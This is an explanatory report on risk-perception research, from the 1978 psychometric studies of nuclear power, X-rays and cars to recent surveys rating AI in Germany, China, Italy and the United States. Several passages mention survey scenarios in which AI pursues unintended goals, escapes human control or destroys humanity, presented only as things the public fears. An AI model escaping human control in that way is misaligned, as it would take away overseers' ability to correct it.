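# How the public perceives the risk of advanced AI compared with familiar hazards

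## How do researchers measure what people dread?

Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, regardless of its measured toll. Researchers study how people judge the risks of activities, substances and technologies, and why those judgements differ so much between hazards. Psychologists developed the field in the 1970s by studying hazards such as nuclear power, cars, handguns and X-rays. In their main method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on several scales, and researchers then look for the few dimensions that explain the ratings.

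Advanced AI came late to this list. Some people worry that others will use AI to do harm, and some worry that AI systems will pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Aircraft, medicines and cars are obvious comparisons because their makers must test them and are responsible for defects. Whether these comparisons are relevant to people's fears depends on which qualities of a hazard cause fear. The founding 1978 study did not cover AI, but later researchers adopted its scales, and newer projects such as the Basel Risk Norms rate AI on similar ones.

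### Death counts and judgements of risk

The field began with the question "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it using data on the risks society already tolerated. He assumed that trial and error had brought risks and benefits into a roughly optimal balance. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that doubts about Starr's assumptions led them and their colleagues to ask people about risk directly.

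*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared people's risk ratings of 30 activities and technologies with technical estimates of annual deaths, which the researchers could find for 25 of them. Experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. For example, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, but the experts ranked them 7th.

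People often misjudge how many deaths a hazard causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described experiments in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often Americans die from each of 41 causes. The participants usually knew which causes killed the most and fewest people, but they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, though diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. Their errors resembled the biases in newspaper coverage. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the deaths that two newspapers reported (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and at 0.85 or more when the researchers held the true frequencies constant. It is unclear whether the coverage shaped people's estimates, since editors may print what readers already care about.

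Lay people's ratings of "risk" reflected something besides the number of deaths in an average year. When researchers asked them specifically for annual deaths, their estimates were somewhat like the technical ones, but their risk ratings still departed from their own estimates, so ignorance of the numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

Fear of disaster was one possible explanation for the excess. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, but a review committee later said it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, so the official figure was uncertain too. Fear of disaster could account for much or all of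 the excess for nuclear power, but not for the whole list, because disaster plays only a small part in most of the other hazards.

### Thirty hazards on nine scales

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study in 1978, with Starr's question as its title. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, rated thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, food colouring, handguns, pesticides and commercial aviation. Some participants judged each item's benefits to society and others its risk of death. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that an item twice as risky got 20. They then said how much safer or riskier each item would have to be to reach an acceptable level of risk. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that this was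 "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

In the last part of the study, every participant rated all thirty items on nine scales, each from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) give the wording of the scales in *What makes risk acceptable?* and kept it almost unchanged when they repeated the study decades later.

On the *voluntariness* scale, participants judged whether people take on the risk willingly. For *control*, they judged whether someone exposed to the risk can avoid death or serious injury by personal skill or diligence. For *immediacy*, they judged whether death or injury comes at once or later, and for *newness*, whether the risk is novel or old and familiar. In two separate ratings, they judged how precisely the risk is known to the people exposed to it and to science.

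The remaining scales concern the harm itself. *Chronic–catastrophic* separates hazards that kill people one at a time from hazards that kill large numbers at once. *Common–dread* separates risks people have learned to live with and can think about fairly calmly from risks they dread at gut level. *Severity* is how likely a mishap or illness is to be fatal when it happens.

The researchers then averaged across participants, producing a table with thirty rows, one per hazard, and nine columns. Much of the information in such a table is redundant. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's version, hazards that people take on involuntarily also tend to be hazards they cannot control, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value. The two knowledge columns are even more strongly correlated, at 0.85.

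Factor analysis combines the nine overlapping scales into a few composite scores, called factors, each of which is a weighted sum of all nine. In the version these studies use, the first factor captures as much of the variation in the table as a single score can, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on until further factors add little. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its *loading* on that factor. Researchers look at which scales load heavily on the same factor and use their judgement to name it.

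Two factors sufficed. Together they covered 80% of the variation in the 1978 table and 84% in Fox-Glassman and Weber's, where a third factor would have added only another 6%. *Dread risk* is the dimension that groups hazards seen as uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and frightening at gut level. *Unknown risk* groups hazards seen as new, delayed in effect, and poorly understood by science or by those exposed. (The 1978 paper used the labels "severity" and "technological risk", and the names now in use came with later studies.)

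### The map of hazards

Each hazard's two scores can be plotted as a point on a map. The best-known map is in Slovic's review article for *Science*, *Perception of risk* (1987), with dread on the horizontal axis and the unknown on the vertical. It uses a longer list of hazards and 18 characteristics instead of nine. A few of the hazards illustrate the map's four corners.

| | Low dread | High dread |
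|---|---|---|
| **High unknown** | Microwave ovens, water chlorination, oral contraceptives, antibiotics | DNA technology, radioactive waste, nuclear reactor accidents, satellite crashes |
| **Low unknown** | Bicycles, power mowers, recreational boating, cars | Nerve gas accidents, coal mining, large dams, commercial aviation |

A hazard's position on the map predicts lay attitudes to it fairly well, mostly because of the horizontal axis, dread. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier lay people rate it, the more they want its risk reduced and the more they favour strict regulation. Experts' ratings are much less closely related to the map. Across the original thirty hazards, lay people's average ratings of perceived risk correlated at 0.68 with dread but only 0.05 with familiarity, so novelty alone was almost unrelated to how risky people thought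 a hazard was.

The unknown dimension matters more for how people interpret accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths and was forecast to cause few or no later cancers, yet it changed the regulation and economics of the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues proposed that people had read it as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. To test this, they asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would warn society of similar or worse ones to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, at 0.71 with the unknown and at 0.92 with the two combined. A small accident with a poorly understood technology can suggest that more will follow, in a way that a bus skidding on ice does not.

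### Nuclear power, X-rays, cars and airliners

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013 with 83 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the other 75, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits, and all completed the nine scales. The thirty hazards ranked in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. The average ratings in 2013 for four of the hazards were as follows.

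| | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 | 34 |
| Perceived benefit (lowest item = 10) | 58 | 44 | 60 | 51 |
| Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 | 2.88 |
| Immediacy (7 = delayed) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 2.23 | 2.36 |
| Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 | 2.63 |
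| Known to science (7 = not known) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| Control (1 = uncontrollable) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 | 2.68 |
| Newness (1 = new) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 | 5.47 |
| Chronic–catastrophic (7 = catastrophic) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 | 6.00 |
| Common–dread (7 = dread) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 4.49 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 | 5.57 |

Note that control and newness run the opposite way from the others, so that a low number is the alarming one.

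Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants rated nuclear power more than three times as risky. The difference comes from the bottom rows of the table, where participants pictured X-rays as killing people one at a time, after a delay and not very often, and nuclear power as killing many at once. It does not come from a belief that one kind of radiation is less well understood, because the two knowledge rows are nearly the same for both. On five of the nine scales (voluntariness, control, newness, dread and severity), nuclear power had the most alarming average of all thirty hazards. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had suggested in *Facts vs. Fears* that people carry over their image of nuclear weapons to power stations but not to X-rays. This is plausible, but the ratings cannot confirm it.

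Based on the numbers, cars and airliners are probably the clearer example of how dread differs from perceived risk.

Participants dreaded flying far more than driving, thought it more catastrophic and felt they had less control over it, but they rated driving as riskier, 50 to 34. They were asked about the risk of dying, and they seem not to have let dread determine their answers. The aviation figures may be a little high because an Asiana Airlines jet had crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, a few weeks before the survey.

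Being unknown does not make a hazard seem riskier overall. When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted average perceived risk from the two factors, which together explained 60% of its variation, higher dread went with higher ratings, and higher scores on the unknown factor went with lower ratings by about as much. Handguns topped the risk list at 77, with smoking and firefighting not far below, and the dangers of all three are well known. Nuclear power, which stood out on both factors in 1978, had slipped to tenth of thirty on the unknown factor but was still second on perceived risk. The results for individual scales are less reliable. When the two researchers entered all nine scales into one equation, more controllable hazards came out as riskier, which probably reflects the difficulty of separating nine overlapping scales with thirty data points more than it reflects people's fears.

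### Averages and individuals

All the figures so far are averages over people, and most criticism of the method has focused on this averaging. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the psychometric model explains only around 20% of the variance in the raw data. An earlier critique, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, gave the same figure and attributed the model's apparent success to "a statistical illusion" that comes from working with mean values.

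Averaging ratings across people can make scales seem to explain more of individual opinion than they do. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in individual risk ratings reflects differences between hazards that everyone perceives alike, and that the rest is personal and unrelated from one rater to the next. Averaging over 33 people leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the personal part by 33. The shared part then makes up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/33), or about 89%, of the variation in the averages. Scales that captured it perfectly would explain 20% of the variation in individual ratings but 89% of the variation in the averages. Real raters do disagree a good deal. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants scored 0.37 for perceived risk, compared with 0.50 for the more uniform group of 1978.

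Slovic and colleagues, who founded this approach, reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people to see whether those who dreaded a given hazard more also rated it riskier. Dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 across hazards, but the average correlation among people rating the same hazard was only 0.19. For nuclear power it was 0.24. The researchers called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals and gave a reason to expect low correlations. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do. An earlier team had addressed this by seeking out people who disagreed, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and had found many of the familiar relationships among its 367 respondents.

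Later work mostly supports the founders' findings, with qualifications. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, analysed 131 Norwich residents' answers both as averages and person by person. Some of the strong correlations between scales disappeared at the individual level, but most of the scales were still related to perceived risk. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, pointed out that critics had usually both stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In data from Santiago, Chile, each change lowered the explained variance by a similar amount. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) likewise reported more explanatory power for individual participants than researchers had previously thought.

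The criticism of averaging is therefore right about the size of the effects but casts less doubt on their direction. The ratings are good evidence that the public as a whole dreads nuclear power more than X-rays, but poor evidence of why some people fear reactors and others don't.

### What the scales leave out, and where control belongs

Factor analysis can find only dimensions that the researchers' rating scales cover. Sjöberg reported that adding a factor for "unnatural risk" improved the model considerably. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) lists "Tampering with Nature" among the elements missing from the standard account of how people respond to technology. Scales can also elicit concerns that people don't raise themselves. In one survey about industrial facilities, respondents answering in their own words did not mention future generations, although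 people readily express concern for them when a questionnaire includes a scale for it. People also group hazards by features the scales miss. When asked which hazards resemble each other, they put homicide with war and terrorism, even though it is rated very differently on the usual characteristics.

The number of dimensions is not fixed either. In *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) note that a third factor, the number of people exposed, has repeatedly appeared alongside dread and the unknown. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a University at Buffalo study of how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, found a different third factor for two of the four, made up of lack of control and involuntary exposure. For all four, catastrophic impact, gut dread and fatal consequences grouped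 together on the dread dimension, and the two knowledge scales grouped together on the unknown dimension.

The Buffalo researchers analysed differences among people's views of a single disease or vaccine, while the 1978 team compared hazards with one another, so some of the mismatch may come from the change of focus that Bronfman and colleagues described. But earlier studies had already placed control differently. In 1978 it loaded mainly on the factor that became unknown risk (0.83 in size, against 0.24 on the other), and in 2013 mainly on dread (0.88 against 0.34). Voluntariness also shifted, from unknown risk alone to an even split between the two. A dread score for AI could therefore mean different things depending on whether the researcher included control in it, and ratings of how controllable people think AI is need to be reported separately.

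## Where does AI fall on the scales for dread, novelty and control?

At least one research team has asked people to rate AI on all nine of the scales in use since 1978. Other teams have asked about particular uses of AI, imagined futures or tools like ChatGPT. These studies give partial answers on perceived risk, novelty and control, but they don't firmly place AI on the map beside nuclear power and cars.

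### AI in a list of 1,004 risks

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) provides the widest-ranging ratings. Its data set, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, nuclear energy and vaccination. The team selected these from more than 10,000 common nouns and verbs, keeping those that people, with some help from software, judged to be possible risks. All the raters were native English speakers who took part online.

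One group of 1,506 people rated riskiness from −100 (safe) to +100 (risky). Each person rated about 100 of the risks, so each risk received roughly 150 ratings. A second group of 2,360 people rated the nine qualities, from voluntariness to severity, on scales from 1 to 7. Each of them rated 20 risks, so each average is based on ratings from about 47 people.

Comparing AI with older hazards requires AI's own average ratings. The article prints no separate ratings for AI, nuclear energy or vaccination. The team's slides, *Semantic Accounts of Risk Perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff), don't either, though they explain the rating task with chess, dogs and nuclear power as examples. The team placed its data in an online repository, but a search found no published table or summary with AI's scores, so this report has no Basel figure for AI to compare with those for nuclear energy, vaccination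 or an everyday hazard such as the car.

The scores would also be old. Data collection ended on 10 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the raters judged AI before most people had talked with it.

The wording of the questions also makes AI hard to rate. Both the immediacy question ("Is death from this risk immediate or delayed?") and the chronic–catastrophic question presupposed that the risk kills people. Anyone can answer them for cars, but a rater who sees only the words "artificial intelligence" must first decide how it would kill anybody. One may picture a military drone and another a chess program, so an average of 4 could mean that most people gave a middling answer or that they were thinking of different things.

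Hussain and colleagues reduced the nine scales in the Basel data to a few composite scores, much as the 1978 team had. The first two scores accounted for almost 80% of the variation, and most of that came from the first. That first score grouped gut dread with fatality and correlated at 0.82 with riskiness. The second explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth.

With 1,004 risks instead of thirty, the division into a dread axis and an unknown axis partly broke down. Some of the scales expected to belong to unknown risk, including newness, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second, so novelty did not form its own dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found a similar instability for diseases and vaccines. A high novelty score for AI therefore can't simply be treated as separate from dread.

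Together, the nine scales still predicted 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness among risks held back from the statistical model. When the researchers added data on free associations (the words that come to mind when people see a cue word), the figure rose to 91.0%. Part of the gain came from the emotional tone of the words and how common they are. The scales therefore miss something systematic about how people judge risks. This could matter for AI, which many of the raters in 2022 would have known mostly from news and fiction, though the researchers did not test that.

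### Risk, benefit and likelihood in 71 scenarios

Another way to deal with the vagueness of "artificial intelligence" is to ask people about specific statements. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, a broadly representative sample with a median age of 51. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, so each statement received about 230 ratings. The statements ranged from AI improving health to AI destroying humanity.

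Participants judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they felt positive or negative about it overall (a rating the researchers call "value"). The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where 0 is neutral. They also asked about harm to society, but dropped the question because the answers correlated so strongly (0.93) with those about personal risk.

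The average scenario scored +34.7 on risk, −5.2 on benefit and −19.7 on value. These averages depend on which statements the researchers chose, and many of those statements were unpleasant, so the differences between scenarios are more useful.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| escapes human control | +18.1 | +57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
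| independently writes news | +55.5 | +50.3 | −4.3 | −23.2 |
| decides on medical treatments | +29.7 | +45.9 | +5.8 | −15.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| flies airplanes autonomously | +25.2 | +37.0 | +14.2 | −7.2 |
| drives cars independently | +68.9 | +36.1 | +22.3 | +3.6 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47.0 | +20.9 | +32.3 | +16.0 |
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | +34.0 | −5.9 | +25.9 | +18.1 |

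Risk ratings varied widely across uses of AI, so a single rating for "AI" would average over very different judgments. Participants rated misuse by criminals the riskiest of all 71 statements, but considered chatting with elderly people slightly safer than neutral. They gave self-driving cars and self-flying aircraft almost equal risk ratings, close to the average for the whole list.

Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in value across the 71 statements. A statement that scored ten points higher on benefit scored about seven points higher on value if its risk was the same (a weight of +0.710), while one that scored ten points higher on risk scored about five points lower on value if its benefit was the same (−0.504). Allowing risk and benefit to interact changed the weights to +0.672 for benefit and −0.490 for risk.

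Brauner and colleagues conclude that perceived benefits shape attitudes to AI more than perceived risks do. A one-point change in perceived benefit does have a larger effect than a one-point change in perceived risk, but risk accounts for most of the negative average attitude. The average risk rating was far from zero and contributed about −17 points (−0.504 × 34.7), while the average benefit rating was close to zero and contributed about −4 (0.710 × −5.2).

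The 96.4% figure warrants the same caution as the older psychometric results because it describes averages over about 230 people per statement. Age, gender, readiness for technology and self-rated readiness for AI together explained only about 6% of the variation between individuals in how risky they found the scenarios. Older people rated the scenarios somewhat riskier, and people who felt more comfortable with AI rated them somewhat less risky.

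Across scenarios, expected likelihood had no statistically significant correlation with risk (0.15), benefit (0.28) or value (0.05). The weak link with risk is less surprising given that the personal-risk question was meant to cover how risky a scenario would be if it came true, regardless of how likely it was.

"Destroys humanity" ranked 28th for risk, below AI that writes the news. It should have ranked at or near the top if people had judged risk purely on the assumption that each scenario happened. Some participants may have rated it lower because they thought it far-fetched, and it scored well below neutral on likelihood. Others may have had trouble taking the statement seriously enough to rate it. Whatever the cause, the risk scores for extreme scenarios do not reflect only how bad people think those outcomes would be.

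### Germany and China compared

Germans may not be typical. In a smaller study with the same 71 statements, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, compared 52 participants from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants rated the scenarios as less risky than the German participants did (+3.5 on average, against +18.4) and more beneficial (+21.5 against +7.1). The average rating for value was positive in the Chinese group (+19.7) and negative in the German group (−11.9). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the scenarios were.

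The groups also seemed to weigh risks and benefits differently. Risk and benefit counted about equally towards value among the Chinese participants (−0.463 and +0.484), while benefit counted for about twice as much as risk among the Germans (+0.715 against −0.337). The two ratings explained less of the variation in value among the Chinese participants (63%) than among the Germans (84%), so something else was affecting Chinese opinions. The researchers suggest it was trust in government, but they did not measure this.

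The researchers recruited both convenience samples through their own social networks, and most participants were young and well educated, with median ages of 25 in the German group and 28 in the Chinese one. In the larger German study, 1,100 participants gave the same scenarios an average risk of +34.7, about 16 points above the young Germans in the comparison. That difference is about as large as the 15-point gap between the young Germans and the Chinese participants, so the choice of sample within a country could affect perceived risk as much as the choice of country.

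The results for single statements are even less reliable, because each person rated 15 statements and each figure therefore comes from only about a dozen people. One of the widest gaps is for AI that humans can no longer control, which the German participants rated at +70.4 on personal risk and the Chinese participants at +6.7. But the same German group gave AI that "increases social justice" a higher risk, +83.3. A larger sample seems unlikely to agree, and the 1,100 Germans gave it +28.3. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about individual statements and base their conclusions on the overall averages. The direction of the overall difference is plausible, since an earlier German–Chinese comparison that they cite also found more acceptance of AI in China, though it found no matching difference in fear.

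### Unfamiliar, but not rated very risky

None of the scenario ratings covers dread or novelty. The closest thing to a modern psychometric study of these is an Italian one, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 300 workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. They rated seven digital hazards, first for overall risk and then on nine items based on the classic scales. The researchers averaged five of the items into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score. The overall risk rating and both scores run from 1 to 7.

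| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored highest of the seven hazards for being unknown, almost a full point above the next hazard, and was the only one above the midpoint of 4. It ranked fourth on dread and second from the bottom on overall risk, far below malware and phishing.

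Unfamiliarity evidently did not make generative AI seem dangerous. The correlation between how unknown participants found it and how risky they rated it was −0.05, practically zero. The correlation between dread and risk was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. This matches the older finding that dread tracks perceived risk much better than novelty does. Here the pattern holds across individuals rating a single hazard, where such correlations are usually weak.

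Participants also disagreed more about the riskiness of generative AI than about that of any other hazard, though there was more agreement that it was poorly understood. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of answers, and every group gave generative AI a higher unknown score than any other threat. The group with the highest self-rated expertise in cybersecurity gave it 4.07, which was still higher than any group's score for any other threat. Knowing about digital security therefore did not make AI seem familiar.

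The low risk rating is little evidence of how people see advanced AI, however. The questionnaire defined generative AI as technology that produces original content such as text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL·E as examples. Participants were therefore rating products that many of them could already use. They were also comparing these products with malware and theft, which are harmful by definition, whereas generative AI has benefits. Internet browsing, the other everyday activity on the list that people do mostly for its benefits, also got a low rating.

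The study sampled Italian-speaking workers who used digital tools in their jobs, and it received funding from an IT company that employed one of the researchers. The researchers state that the company had no part in the design or analysis. A bigger limitation for placing AI on the map is that they published only the two combined scores. The average of 4.39 on dread may combine a high rating for uncontrollability with a low one for fatality. The dread score included the number of people exposed, but not the classic question about killing many people at once.

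### Control by whom?

Control is the quality most often linked with advanced AI, and survey questions have covered several kinds of it. The 1978 scale concerns personal control, the ability of those exposed to a risk to protect themselves by skill or care. This is different from humanity's ability to correct or switch off an AI system. A person might believe that engineers have AI firmly under control and still feel unable to avoid its effects on their own job or loan application.

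The German scenario study deals mostly with collective control. Participants leaned slightly towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years (+18.1 on likelihood), and they rated this the eighth riskiest of the 71 scenarios. They leaned slightly against the statement that AI will always be subordinate to people in working life (−4.7). When Brauner and colleagues asked what the regulation of AI should focus on most, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most common answer. Someone who thinks AI is easy to control could still choose human control, so the question measures what people want from governments rather than how controllable they think AI is now.

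Researchers have studied personal control less. Carbone and colleagues asked whether the harmful effects of generative AI are controllable but published the answer only as part of the dread score. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, asked people whether AI makes important areas of their lives feel uncontrollable and whether it makes them feel powerless. Those questions resemble the 1978 scale because they concern control over one's own life, but they do not cover whether skill or care would help.

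A related quality is how much an AI system does without a person involved. For *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 people in Germany about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. They distinguished between AI that recognises patterns, makes predictions, recommends actions or makes decisions itself. Perceived threat rose with the system's autonomy in all three fields. In medicine, people felt little threat from AI that detected an illness or recommended a therapy, but more from AI that decided on the treatment by itself.

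The later scenario ratings fit this pattern. AI that carries out medical diagnoses scored +20.9 on personal risk, and AI that decides on treatments scored +45.9. Both scenarios are medical, and the main difference is who makes the decision. Both studies come from Germany, and neither tested whether people were reacting to the AI's autonomy or thought a wrong treatment was worse than a wrong diagnosis.

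The nine classic scales from 1978 don't measure how independently a technology acts, because researchers had no need to ask this about hazards such as bicycles and X-ray machines. Some of the reaction to AI's autonomy may show up in ratings of control or dread, but a researcher using only the original scales could not tell how much.

### A profile of AI, scale by scale

We found no study since 2023 in which people rated AI beside classic hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and cars on the full set of scales. In the existing studies, the Basel raters judged two words, the German and Chinese participants judged scenarios, and the Italian workers judged current products. None of them rated advanced AI, meaning systems more capable than today's and able to act with little supervision, as a single hazard.

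The profile below therefore combines evidence of unequal strength. "Measured" means researchers have published a rating of AI on that quality. "Inferred" means answers to other questions suggest whether AI would rate high or low. "Unmeasured" means no published figure isolates the quality. The Basel ratings do not count as measured because the figures for AI are unpublished.

| Quality | Status | Where AI seems to fall |
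|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Measured for generative AI and for scenarios | 3.94 out of 7 in Italy, second lowest of seven digital hazards; from −22.5 to +68.4 across the German scenarios |
| Dread risk (combined score) | Measured for generative AI | 4.39 out of 7, in the middle of the seven |
| Unknown risk (combined score) | Measured for generative AI | 4.50 out of 7, the highest of the seven |
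| Voluntariness | Inferred, weakly | Probably towards involuntary: Germans expect AI to monitor both private life (+55.6) and public behaviour (+55.2) |
| Immediacy | Unmeasured | Part of the unknown score only |
| Known to those exposed | Inferred | Probably towards not known, given the high unknown score |
| Known to science | Inferred, weakly | Possibly towards not known, for the same reason |
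| Control | Inferred | Probably towards uncontrollable: Germans lean towards expecting AI to escape human control (+18.1), though this is collective control |
| Newness | Inferred | Probably towards new, given the high unknown score |
| Chronic–catastrophic | Unmeasured | Germans lean against AI destroying humanity within ten years (−19.8), but that is a judgement of likelihood |
| Common–dread | Unmeasured | Part of a middling dread score only |
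| Severity | Unmeasured | Part of the dread score only |

Generative AI's combined unknown score is so far above the rest that newness and lack of knowledge probably both contributed to it, although a long expected delay before any harm could explain some of the gap. Its combined dread score is in the middle of the list, so we can infer little from it about how AI scored on any one of the five dread items.

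The most serious gap is catastrophic potential, which set nuclear power apart from X-rays in the older ratings. A rating of ChatGPT is also least likely to carry over to advanced AI on this scale, because a person can think a chatbot harmless and still believe that a later system could kill a great many people. The Basel repository should contain such a rating for the term "artificial intelligence" as people understood it in 2022. For advanced AI, researchers would have to describe the system to participants before asking, and their description would probably affect the rating.

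## How do people rank AI against nuclear war, climate change and other threats?

Several surveys have listed AI alongside wars, diseases and disasters. People answered a single question about every item, such as how afraid they are of it or how likely it is to end humanity, rather than rating it on the nine scales. Since 2024, AI has ranked as high as first and as low as 24th, and much of the difference comes from how researchers asked.

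### American fears in 2026

Since 2014, Chapman University in California has run the Survey of American Fears, which ranks fears by the share of participants who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each one. The university surveyed 1,221 adults online in April 2026, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese news report on the results. In the results, published on 20 October, AI was in the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

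The 2026 percentages below are from Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a report by the science news site Phys.org. The 2025 figures are from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), which lists all 67 fears in that year's survey.

| Rank in 2026 | Fear | Afraid or very afraid, 2026 | Same item in 2025 (rank) |
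|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% | 69.1% (1st) |
| 2 | US involvement in another world war | 58.0% | 55.3% (6th) |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% | Not on the list |
| 4 | A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% | 58.9% (2nd) |
| 5= | A loved one dying | 50.6% | 55.3% (5th) |
| 5= | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6% | 58.2% (3rd) |
| 7 | AI hurting the economy | 49.7% | Not on the list |
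| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9% | 52.7% (10th) |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2% | 52.3% (12th) |
| 10 | Terrorist attack | 47.3% | 49.9% (15th) |

Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, took the ranking to mean that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis in the family, but the figures don't support that. The shares of people afraid of AI harming politics and of a loved one becoming seriously ill differ by 0.1 percentage points, or about one person in a sample of 1,221. AI hurting the economy ranked below both illness and death in the family. The percentages also show how many people are afraid but show little about how strongly they feel, so half the country could be mildly afraid of AI and terrified of losing a parent.

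AI could hardly have reached the top ten in this way earlier, because Chapman had not asked about AI's effects on politics or the economy. The 2024 and 2025 lists each had one AI item, on AI replacing people in the workforce. It ranked 24th of 85 in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), with 46.8%, and 17th of 67 the following year, with 49.2%. For 2026 the researchers added a separate set of AI questions, which gave AI more chances to rank high. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) mentions five AI fears in the top 25, covering politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships.

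The fear of AI replacing people at work, which was on the list in all three years, missed the top ten in 2026. Terrorist attacks ranked tenth at 47.3%, so at most 47.3% of participants had this fear about AI, at least 1.9 points fewer than in 2025. That drop is too small to show that the fear has eased, but responses to the only AI question Chapman has repeated show no sign of growing fear.

Fear fell for seven of the eight items in the 2026 top ten that also appeared in 2025, and rose only for world war. Some of these changes could be due to chance. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) gives a margin of error of ±3.6 points for the 2025 survey of 1,015 people. If the 2026 survey was about as precise, a change would have to be roughly five points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation. The falls for corruption, economic collapse and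 a loved one's illness are all larger than that.

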